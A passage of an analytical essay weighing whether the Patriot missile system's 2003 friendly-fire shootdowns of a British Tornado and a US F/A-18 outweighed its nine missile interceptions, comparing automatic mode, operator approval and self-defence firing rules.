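There were about 4,600 coalition sorties for each ballistic missile (the Board rounded this to 4,000). If missing a missile and shooting down a friendly aircraft are equally bad, then under the threshold formula a battery should fire only if the evidence is about 4,600 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If missing a missile is 14 times as bad, the ratio still has to be about 330.

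Automatic mode suits heavy missile attacks, when the threshold for firing should be low and waiting for an operator to approve each shot might let missiles through. In 2003 a low threshold was dangerous because almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Board called the largely automatic operation "a poor match" to the conditions.

The mismatch was probably worst for anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft usually launch these, and coalition forces had quickly gained control of the air, as Brookings notes. The threshold for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile should therefore have been extremely high, but the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The British inquiry said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

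### Did the Patriot do more good than harm?

The Patriot killed three friendly aircrew and stopped eight or nine missiles. The Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims all nine and says the system "undoubtedly saved many lives", but doesn't estimate how many.

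In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software kept it from stopping a Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. If each of the nine missiles in 2003 had even a 1.2 percent chance of killing 28 people, stopping them would have saved three lives on average, as many as died in the two shootdowns. For someone who thinks a death by friendly fire is five times as bad as a death by enemy fire, the break-even chance would be about 6 percent.

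The 1991 Scud strike on Dhahran was unusually deadly. Iraq fired no Scuds in 2003, and the shorter-range missiles it did fire might have done less damage. But the coalition was worried about chemical warheads, which could have made a hit much worse. The value of the system as a whole probably outweighed its errors, although this depends on how much harm the intercepted missiles would have done.

The missiles that the Patriots didn't engage are little guide to that harm. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles. Of the 14 that the Patriots didn't engage, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson who said that crews had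 held fire on six missiles because of where they were going to land. The nine missiles that the Patriots engaged were heading for defended areas, so they were probably more dangerous than the rest.

The total should also include the effect of the restriction imposed after the second shootdown. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If it had, any resulting deaths would have been partly due to the Patriot's earlier errors.

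### Did automatic mode earn its place?

The Patriot could pass this test even if its automatic mode did more harm than good. The baseline for automatic mode is the same system with an operator approving each shot. An operator approved the shot that killed the Tornado's two crew members, so automatic mode accounts for at most one of the three deaths. On Lewis's account, an operator also approved the second shot, so automatic mode would account for none. Even on Hawley's account, the officer believed a missile was coming and might have approved the shot if the system had required approval.

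Automatic mode would therefore have been worthwhile even if it achieved little. Suppose waiting for approval would have let one of the nine missiles through. If that missile had more than a 1-in-28 chance of killing as many people as the Dhahran strike did, automatic mode would have saved more than one life on average.

But approval needn't have been slow. Hawley is surely right that people can't manage every step of intercepting a ballistic missile. They can still press a button to start an automatic engagement. The Army later added a setting for this called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Compared with Weapon Safe, automatic mode saves only the time it takes to consent. Iraq's FROG-7 missiles left roughly 90 seconds for detection and engagement, so taking ten seconds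 to consent would have used about a ninth of that time.

In a mass attack those seconds could matter a great deal. But in 2003 Iraq fired nine missiles at defended areas over several weeks. Unless several arrived at once, a crew could probably have approved each shot. Automatic mode probably added little, and according to Hawley it made the second shootdown possible.

### The case against firing in self-defence

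The decision to let batteries fire in self-defence looks worse than the decision to use automatic mode. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, but their crews were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Ten of the 11 engagements were against apparent ballistic missiles, nine of which were real. The remaining engagement was against an apparent anti-radiation missile that was actually the Tornado.

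The F-16 incident gives some idea of the harm that holding fire might have caused. A day or two after the Tornado was lost, the F-16's pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at the battery that had locked on to the jet. It destroyed the battery's radar but injured nobody. One hit is not enough to conclude that such missiles are usually harmless to crews, and losing a radar could leave troops exposed to the next ballistic missile. Still, the incident suggests that a battery may risk losing equipment if it waits too long, rather than killing two people by firing too early. Lewis has argued for accepting more risk to machines to gain time to identify a target.

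The worst outcomes strengthen the case for waiting. If other batteries used the same broad criteria, the same mistake could have happened at any of them. Scharre argues that human operators prevented more shootdowns because they could halt the system once something had gone wrong. The harm also went beyond the two deaths, since the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war, and an ally had shot it down.

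A withdrawal rule that counted near misses might have suspended self-defence shots after the F-16 incident. That suspension probably wouldn't have saved the F/A-18, because the system had labelled the jet a ballistic missile. Preventing that shot would have required a separate rule for false ballistic-missile tracks.

### What was to blame

Hawley puts much of the blame on how the Army used automation. The Army trusted the system too much, gave crews short courses built around rote drills, and moved people to other jobs before they became experts. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, a conclusion that fits the Tornado case well.

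The Board found that Mode 4 worked badly, that air-defence systems didn't share information, and that the Patriot's software and procedures gave operators too little control. It recommended fixing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and involving operators more.

*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, engineers settle a system's requirements at the start, and users can test it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The article argues that more experienced operators probably wouldn't have helped much in 2003, because they would have had just as little time and information. Hawley criticizes the waterfall method on similar grounds, so they disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done.

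The fixes can be compared by asking whether each would have prevented the two losses.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working transponder check | Yes | Unclear |
| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No |
| Operator approves every shot | No, the crew approved it | Perhaps on Hawley's account, no on Lewis's |
| Wait for more evidence | Probably | Perhaps |

*Machine Failing* is persuasive about the Tornado, since tests had exposed the problem and nobody corrected it, though better software development wouldn't have repaired the aircraft's own transponder. The argument is weaker for the F/A-18 because, as the article accepts, false tracks from nearby radars would have been hard to discover during development. The Board's call for more operator control should also require that operators have enough time and an independent source of information. The Patriot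 crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to refuse to fire but lacked both.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, objects more broadly to calculations like these, arguing that accidents in complex systems come from interactions among people, software and organisations, and that risk assessments go wrong when they treat the initial failures as independent. The Tornado case supports this. The missing communications equipment deprived the Patriot crew of a wider view, and may also have kept them from receiving the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. This is a good reason to study how failures combine, but a commander would still have had to decide whether preventing nine possible missile strikes justified the danger to aircraft.

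### The verdict

On this evidence, the Patriot's owners should have approved it for defence against ballistic missiles, with an operator's consent required before each shot and automatic mode reserved for mass attacks. They should not have let it fire at apparent anti-radiation missiles on the computer's classification alone. They should have required confirmation from a second source, such as another unit's radar or contact with an air controller, and suspended self-defence shots by any battery without one.

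The Army's later rules follow this only in part. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. They may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. In 2003 the computer had labelled both aircraft it shot down as missiles, so this restriction, which depends on the label, would not have prevented either shootdown alone. The Army also changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

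The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary omits figures that could change the verdict. It doesn't give the number of the nine interceptions that happened in automatic mode, the time crews had to respond, or the number of false labels they rejected. If most of the missiles arrived in groups or left crews only seconds to respond, the case for automatic mode would be much stronger. If crews stopped 50 wrong shots and let two through, human review was far more effective than it appears from the two shootdowns alone, and removing it would have been disastrous. But if they stopped only two, review caught just half of the errors, and better identification equipment would have been more urgent than more operator control.
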